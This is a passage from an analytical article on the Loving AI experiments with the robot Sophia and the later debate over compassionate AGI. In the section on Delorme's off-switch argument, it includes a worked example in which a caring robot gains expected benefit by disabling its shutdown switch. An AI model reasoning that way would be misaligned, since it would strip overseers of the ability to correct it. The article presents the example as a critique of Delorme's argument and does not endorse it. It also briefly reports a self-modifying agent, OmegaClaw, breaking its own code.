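The increase in unconditional love is the most convincing of the questionnaire results. It would remain significant after a strict correction for the four questionnaire measures, which requires a p-value below 0.0125, and unconditional love also increased in the first experiment. The increase in loving feelings would not remain significant after the correction. The improvement in mood from the first experiment did not clearly recur, so later summaries that credit the sessions with greater happiness or positivity, such as those by Hanson Robotics and Griggs, describe the Hong Kong results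 better than the California ones.

The fall in detected anger is extremely unlikely to be due to chance, but the network may have mistaken other expressions for anger. People frown when they concentrate on an unfamiliar voice or wait for a slow reply, and a network trained on exaggerated expressions might label those frowns as anger. People would then frown less as they got used to the robot and relaxed.

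### Did the technology cause the effect?

Mossbridge and colleagues wrote that the results suggested the effects were "due to the technology itself, rather than response bias or experimenter style". Their main evidence was the voice-only group, which had the same voice, exercises, questionnaires and research team as the other groups but looked at a blank laptop screen. This group's loving feelings did not change, and its unconditional love barely rose. Unconditional love rose significantly in the robot group (p < 0.05), and the rise in the avatar group was nearly significant (p < 0.07).

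This argument is reasonable and answers some of the doubts about the first experiment, which had no control group. If participants had only wanted to please the team, or if meditation alone made people feel more loving, the voice-only group should have improved too.

But the data are too limited to support it. The paper does not give the size of each group, but its regression figures imply about 14 people with the robot, 11 with the avatar and 10 with the voice. Ten people are too few to show that the voice had no effect. Ordinary loving feelings did not rise significantly in any of the three groups.

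The paper also reports no direct test of whether the groups differed. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that they did. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that love rose by 5 points in the robot group (standard error 2.3) and by 2 points in the voice group (standard error 2.5). The first rise is just significant and the second is not, but the difference between them is 3 points with a standard error of about 3.4, which could easily be chance.

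Even a real difference between the groups would have several possible explanations. The voice-only group had no face, no mirroring and no famous robot in the room. Participants who met Sophia may have expected more from the session and reported more for that reason, so response bias could vary between groups. The study still lacked a group that saw the same face without the mirroring. Hanson Robotics later described sessions "with or without facial mimicry", but the only group without mimicry in the 2018 paper is the voice-only group. The paper does not say whether the team assigned people to groups at random.

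Elsewhere in the same conclusion, the authors wrote more carefully that the conversations "are correlated with" increases in loving feelings, and the experiment supports that wording.

### Sadness and love

The most unexpected result was that people whose detected sadness rose more reported a larger increase in love after the session, while a larger rise in detected happiness went with a smaller increase. The team measured the changes in sadness and happiness from a baseline to the moment when participants opened their eyes after the second meditation, and used the two changes to predict the increase in love. Mossbridge recalled shouting "Eureka!" when she found the link.

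Together the two changes accounted for 31% of the variation in how much love increased (r² = 0.311, p below 0.003). Even useless predictors raise this figure somewhat, and adjusting for 35 people and two predictors lowers it to about 27%, which would still be a substantial relationship. The team had tried four such predictions, and the result remains significant after correcting for all four. It might not remain significant after correcting for every prediction they could have tried, since they could choose from seven emotions and many moments in each session. They had hypothesized only that changes in detected emotions would predict changes in feelings, without specifying sadness or the end of the second meditation.

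The prediction was strong in the robot group (r² = 0.482) and the avatar group (0.713) but absent in the voice-only group (0.048). The researchers took this as further evidence that seeing the android mattered. But in a group of about 11 people, two predictors unrelated to the outcome will produce an r² of 0.2 on average, and estimates vary widely. Participants in all three groups also had their eyes closed during the meditation, so any effect of seeing Sophia must have come from the conversation around it.

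It is also uncertain whether the network was detecting sadness. Mossbridge later wrote that it had difficulty telling sadness from neutrality, and she described the rise as one in "sadness/neutrality". She suggested that people might have been sorry to leave the meditation, more in touch with their sadness, or calmer after five quiet minutes. The negative link between happiness and love does not show which emotion the network detected. Its seven probabilities add up to one, so a face that scores lower on happiness must score higher on something else, which could be neutrality as easily as sadness. The finding may therefore mean that people whose faces were calmest after the meditation felt the most love. That would be a more ordinary result than a link between sadness and love, and meditation alone could explain it.

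Mossbridge concluded more broadly that for love to increase, anger and disgust had to fall first and sadness or neutrality had to rise afterwards. The experiment did not test this, since the team never varied the order.

Hanson Robotics later linked to a longer write-up of the study on Academia.edu, but no journal version or independent replication appears to have followed. A replication by outsiders would be especially useful because the funders included Hanson Robotics, the OpenCog Foundation and SingularityNET, all of which had a stake in the technology. It would need new software, because OpenCog's developers marked the code collection that contains Ghost and OpenPsi as obsolete in 2021. They now list Ghost and the Hanson Robotics work among the "fossils", experiments that were "educational and fun, but turned out to be unworkable".

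## From the experiments to a public case for compassionate AGI, 2018 to 2026

In both experiments, people reported feeling more love after a session with Sophia, but the robot still had almost no understanding of the person it was talking to. The team next planned to give it some, with support from Goertzel's SingularityNET.

### SingularityNET and the "model of mind"

In June 2018, during the Californian sessions, Goertzel wrote that the work on Sophia and OpenCog did not yet involve SingularityNET extensively. He expected this to change soon, because OpenCog could connect to the marketplace and give Sophia extra abilities from the AI programs there. By September SingularityNET was presenting Loving AI as partly its own project. Mossbridge was the first guest on its podcast, and the episode notice, AGI Podcast's *AGI & Unconditional Love* (2018), described a collaboration between SingularityNET,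 Hanson Robotics and the company Lia Inc. The notice left out IONS and the OpenCog Foundation, two of the three original partners, though Mossbridge was still an IONS fellow.

SingularityNET (2019) published the new plan in its February white paper. That year, the developers would give Sophia "a genuine model of mind for the first time", meaning a working internal model of the other person's thoughts, feelings, motivations and intentions. Sophia would learn about people while talking with them, use what it learned in its questions, and improve the model over repeated sessions.

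Suppose, for example, that a participant says "I'm fine" after a long silence. The 2018 software would match the words and the facial expression to a rule and go on to the next exercise. A robot with a model of mind would infer that the person might be bored, or upset and embarrassed to say so, and would ask a question to help find out which. It would also remember the answer the following week.

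According to the white paper, Sophia needed such a model to "genuinely express unconditional love", so by that standard it had not done so in the experiments. The paper described the work as a step toward expressing such love and "eventually feeling" it. But understanding what people feel and want is different from caring about them, and a swindler needs that understanding too. The plan could have made Sophia much better at making people feel loved without bringing it closer to loving them.

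This plan appears to have produced no results, and the team seems never to have reached that stage. In Buddha at the Gas Pump's *Julia Mossbridge interview* from 2026, Mossbridge said the project was trying to teach AI to love, but "as far as we got" was trying to create a robot AI that could help people love.

Loving AI also entered the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a $5 million competition for teams using AI on major social problems. Stone reported that it was in the second round in August 2018. In January 2020 the judges chose ten semifinalists from 34 teams, based on technical performance, present and future impact, and ethics. The Robot Report's *IBM Watson AI XPRIZE announces 10 semifinalist teams* (2020) does not list Loving AI among the ten. It is unclear whether the project was still one of the 34 or had left earlier. The semifinalist closest to it in subject was aifred health, which helped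 doctors choose treatments for depression.

### The dispute over what Sophia understood

The plan to give Sophia a first model of mind came a year after a public argument about whether its makers had exaggerated its intelligence. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, attacked a news interview with the robot. He called Sophia "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI" and told the outlet that it was complicit in a scam, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*. Later that month the Daily Dot quoted a second attack, in which LeCun called Sophia a puppet with "no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says" and objected that many people were being deceived.

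Goertzel replied that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. He told Business Insider that nothing at Facebook or Google was close either, and that he thought it outrageous to call Facebook's narrow AI real and Sophia's fake. He also accused Facebook of using machine learning to manipulate voters, a claim Business Insider considered exaggerated. He attributed the criticism of Sophia to jealousy of the attention the robot received.

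LeCun and Goertzel largely agreed about the software. LeCun's main complaint was about honesty, and Goertzel's comparison with Facebook did not address it. Goertzel had been fairly careful in his descriptions of Sophia, but David Hanson was not when he called the robot "basically alive." In his June post, Goertzel asked whether clear information online was enough, or whether Sophia's creators had a duty to correct the public more aggressively. He did not answer the question there, and called such controversies peripheral and transitional.

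His more interesting point was that people want to relate to Sophia as a character even if you tell them it doesn't understand. If that is true, a loving robot need not deceive anyone. People cry at films without believing the characters are real, and they might take comfort from a robot in the same way. The Loving AI team could have tested this by explaining to half the participants, before they met Sophia, how the script determined its lines. If those people had felt just as loved as the others, LeCun's objection would have been much weaker against the project, though still as strong against the publicity.

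### Delorme's argument that a loving AI would accept being switched off

In 2020, Delorme proposed that an AI with unconditional love for people would accept being switched off. The argument until then had been about how people saw the robot, whereas his proposal was about how a machine would treat them. He described unconditional love as wanting people to be truly happy and at peace, without trying to control them. He wrote that whether anyone could build such an AI was "exactly" the question Mossbridge was working on with Sophia.

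The experiments provide little evidence on that question, because nobody tested what Sophia would do if its goals conflicted with someone's wish to turn it off. A robot that selects scripted lines to lead a meditation has no goals that could create such a conflict.

The argument also has a gap, because a machine that cared only about a person's good could still have a reason to resist the switch. Suppose a household robot plans to give someone a medicine. Using invented numbers, say it estimates a 90% chance that the medicine will do 10 units of good and a 10% chance that it will do 20 units of harm. If the robot disables its switch and goes ahead, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

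Now suppose the robot leaves the switch working, and the person presses it exactly when the medicine would do harm. The expected benefit rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a loving robot should leave the switch alone. But if the person would also press it by mistake in 30% of the cases where the medicine would help, the expected benefit falls to 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. The robot would then do more good by disabling the switch, because it loves the person just as much but trusts their judgement less.

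Delorme could reply that love without control rules this out. In that case the ban on control keeps the switch working, and a programmer still has to define control, including whether it covers hiding the car keys from someone who is drunk. Delorme hoped to avoid such moral questions by having the AI believe, as a fact about the world, that "all is one". But a machine can't work out what to do from a fact alone. With that belief, it might care for everyone as it cares for itself, or it might conclude that losing one person hardly matters.

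Delorme's objection to making an AI indifferent to its off switch also applies to his own proposal. If machines copied themselves, a love that made them accept being switched off would tend to die out just as indifference would, unless people controlled which machines were copied.

Mossbridge's later account of love creates another difficulty. She told Buddha at the Gas Pump that unconditional love is an experience and "does not predict behavior". She gave the example of a parent who runs into the street and smacks a child, which is not a very loving act, though the parent may be feeling unconditional love. She added that the feeling usually, but not always, makes people want to change things in ways that others consider positive. The exceptions are a serious problem if love is meant to be a safety measure. If she is right, even an AI that really felt unconditional love would need separate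 safeguards on its actions.

### The Beneficial AGI Summits

Goertzel and Mossbridge next appeared on the same programme at the Beneficial AGI Summit, which SingularityNET organised in Panama City in February 2024. About 175 people attended in person and 970 online. The summit's *Agenda* lists Goertzel as opening the event, chairing a panel on software and hardware for beneficial AGI, and leading an exercise in imagining life after AGI arrived. It lists Mossbridge as speaking on another panel about how to advance human consciousness and practical ethics before human-level AGI, and what education could contribute.

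The split matched their interests. Goertzel's technical panel, which included David Hanson and Joscha Bach, covered how to build AGI, while Mossbridge's covered how to prepare the people who would build it and live with it.

The second summit took place in Istanbul in October 2025. Mossbridge probably did not give a keynote there. An early summit web page listed her and Hanson among the keynote speakers, but neither was on the list on what appears to be a later page. Mindplex's review, *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025), did not mention her either, though the reviewer followed only selected sessions closely.

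Goertzel told the Istanbul audience that AGI could arrive in two to 15 years through a combination of AI methods, not larger language models alone. He also argued that open, decentralised development could ease international tensions. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, argued at the same event that nobody could reliably control a superintelligence, however it was governed.

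### Goertzel on starting with compassion

Goertzel wants to build an AGI that cares about people from the start and keeps caring as it improves itself, rather than relying on control. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 episode of the interview show Doom Debates, Shapira pressed him on why this should work.

Goertzel's most hopeful idea is that superintelligence may tend toward compassion even if it "starts off kind of nasty". He has tried to convince himself of this but said he hadn't "quite managed to yet". He is more confident of the weaker claim that a compassionate AGI with the right design will probably stay compassionate when it rewrites itself. He said he had a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument for this, using fixed-point theorems.

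Goertzel did not give the details in the debate, but the general idea is that a system's goals are a fixed point if the system keeps them each time it changes itself. In symbols, *S(G) = G*, where *G* is the system's goals and *S(G)* is the goals of the successor it would choose to become. Goertzel also spoke of a basin of attraction, a region of starting points from which a system moves toward the same end, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. He wants to start the AGI well inside the basin that leads to compassion.

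The argument assumes a superintelligence that could simulate the effects of changing its own code and reject any change that would damage its goals. A system about as intelligent as a person cannot predict itself as well, and Goertzel said he had no proof for that stage. He also fears this stage most, because governments and companies would be trying to use such systems for their own ends.

Stability helps only if the starting goals are good. A selfish superintelligence could protect its goals by the same method, and Shapira worried that early versions might settle on something horrible. Goertzel's answer is to get the starting goals right, which he thinks is an ordinary engineering problem made harder because money and talent go to profit and national security.

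He compared it to bringing up children. You could raise a child as you would an attack dog, or you could raise the child to be warm and compassionate, which "often works out well", though without a guarantee. This develops his earlier idea that AI would absorb human values by sharing people's social and emotional lives. When Shapira pointed out that much of a child's compassion may be built in, Goertzel agreed that the capacity for it is. An AGI would therefore need a suitable motivational system, with compassion among its top goals, before people could raise it by working with it on helpful projects.

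The parenting analogy leaves out most of the difficulty. Parents don't have to design a child's capacity for compassion, and if the upbringing fails, the result is one unpleasant adult. Mossbridge had discussed parenting as a model for AI seven years earlier. The notes for *Emotional and loving AI with Julia Mossbridge* (Byford and Mossbridge, 2019) mention that some kids are "jerks".

Goertzel's own experiments had not yet tested compassionate goals. His team was running OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code. The goal system meant to make it benevolent was still to come. OmegaClaw sometimes misunderstood what people wanted, and sometimes changed its code so badly that it stopped working. The team then had it try changes on a clone first, a sensible precaution to keep it from breaking itself.

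It is also uncertain what compassion would become as an AGI develops. Goertzel expects any advanced mind to have two drives, one to preserve itself as a distinct system and one toward "self-transcendence". He uses the term to mean growing into new forms, which a mind could do without caring about anyone. This differs from the self-transcendence that Loving AI aimed for. Goertzel still does not want to fix today's human values in a machine forever, so he needs compassion to survive while almost everything else about the system changes, perhaps including its understanding of compassion.

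### Mossbridge on teaching people first

While Goertzel worked on the machine's goals, Mossbridge focused more on the people around it. In her 2023 essay for Big Think, she argued that one of the first uses of AGI should be to improve human emotional intelligence and the capacity to love, before anyone builds a superintelligence. People would have to decide when to trust it and notice when it was manipulating them, and she thought emotional insight would help protect them.

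She proposed training AIs as teachers of emotional intelligence and love, and having them work first with their own developers and testers. Companies would also bring in people who understand human relationships before giving programmers a list of features. She suggested that this could bring more women and older people into AI development, citing some evidence that both have higher emotional intelligence than younger men. But an AI that teaches people to resist manipulation needs their trust, and they would have to judge whether it deserved that trust before they had learned how.

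By 2026 Mossbridge explained more simply why people come first. AI "learns from however we are", she said on the interview show Buddha at the Gas Pump, so teaching humans to love better will help AI to love better. She has made a chatbot, Student of Humanity, that asks people about their experience. She hopes that with enough users it could learn what being a person is like and represent humanity better than the internet does.

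Goertzel and Mossbridge both expect AI to learn its values from people, but Mossbridge relies more on comparing AI to a mirror. She said AI will do "exactly what we ask it to do". OmegaClaw's failures are a small counterexample, since it tried to do what people asked but misunderstood them. Kinder people would give an AI better examples to learn from, but they could not make it interpret those examples correctly or act on them. Goertzel at least tries to address this problem with his goal system and his work on self-modification.

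When the interviewer suggested giving AI a motherly love for humanity, Mossbridge was wary. Most people both love and hate their mothers, she said, and a motherly AI could provoke the same resentment, including hostility toward women. But she thought AI developers should learn from mothers, who still do most of the work of shaping minds.

### The hope of loving machines for everyone

Mossbridge and Goertzel had both hoped to reach far more people than could meet Sophia in person. Goertzel wanted mass-produced robots, and after the experiments Mossbridge wanted to bring a similar experience "to scale, using AI". Their evidence came from single short sessions, so it cannot show how using a loving machine every evening for a year would affect someone. That person might become more confident with other people or spend less time with them.

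Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made a broader case against such machines in 2025, arguing that companies should not build AI that seems conscious. He expected many people to believe it was conscious and begin to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wanted useful AI that showed as few signs of an inner life as possible. Sophia, which had Saudi citizenship, was an early example of what worried him.

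Loving AI deliberately used those signs in the robot's gaze, smiles and mirrored expressions, and may have needed them. If the voice-only group in the second experiment did worse because it saw no face, a designer who followed Suleyman's advice might lose much of the benefit. Mossbridge's point about the visible gears in Sophia's head suggests a compromise in which a robot has an expressive face but constantly reminds people that it is a machine.

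Mossbridge has since tried another way to reach large numbers of people. She and some former members of the Loving AI team built a web app in which two people look at each other over video while a two-minute recording guides them in a meditation on love. They kept the eye contact and guided meditation from the sessions with Sophia, but decided to "cut the AI out of it entirely". Unlike in those sessions, both participants can feel loved. Mossbridge hopes to use the app between people on opposite sides of political conflicts, including Israelis and people in Gaza.
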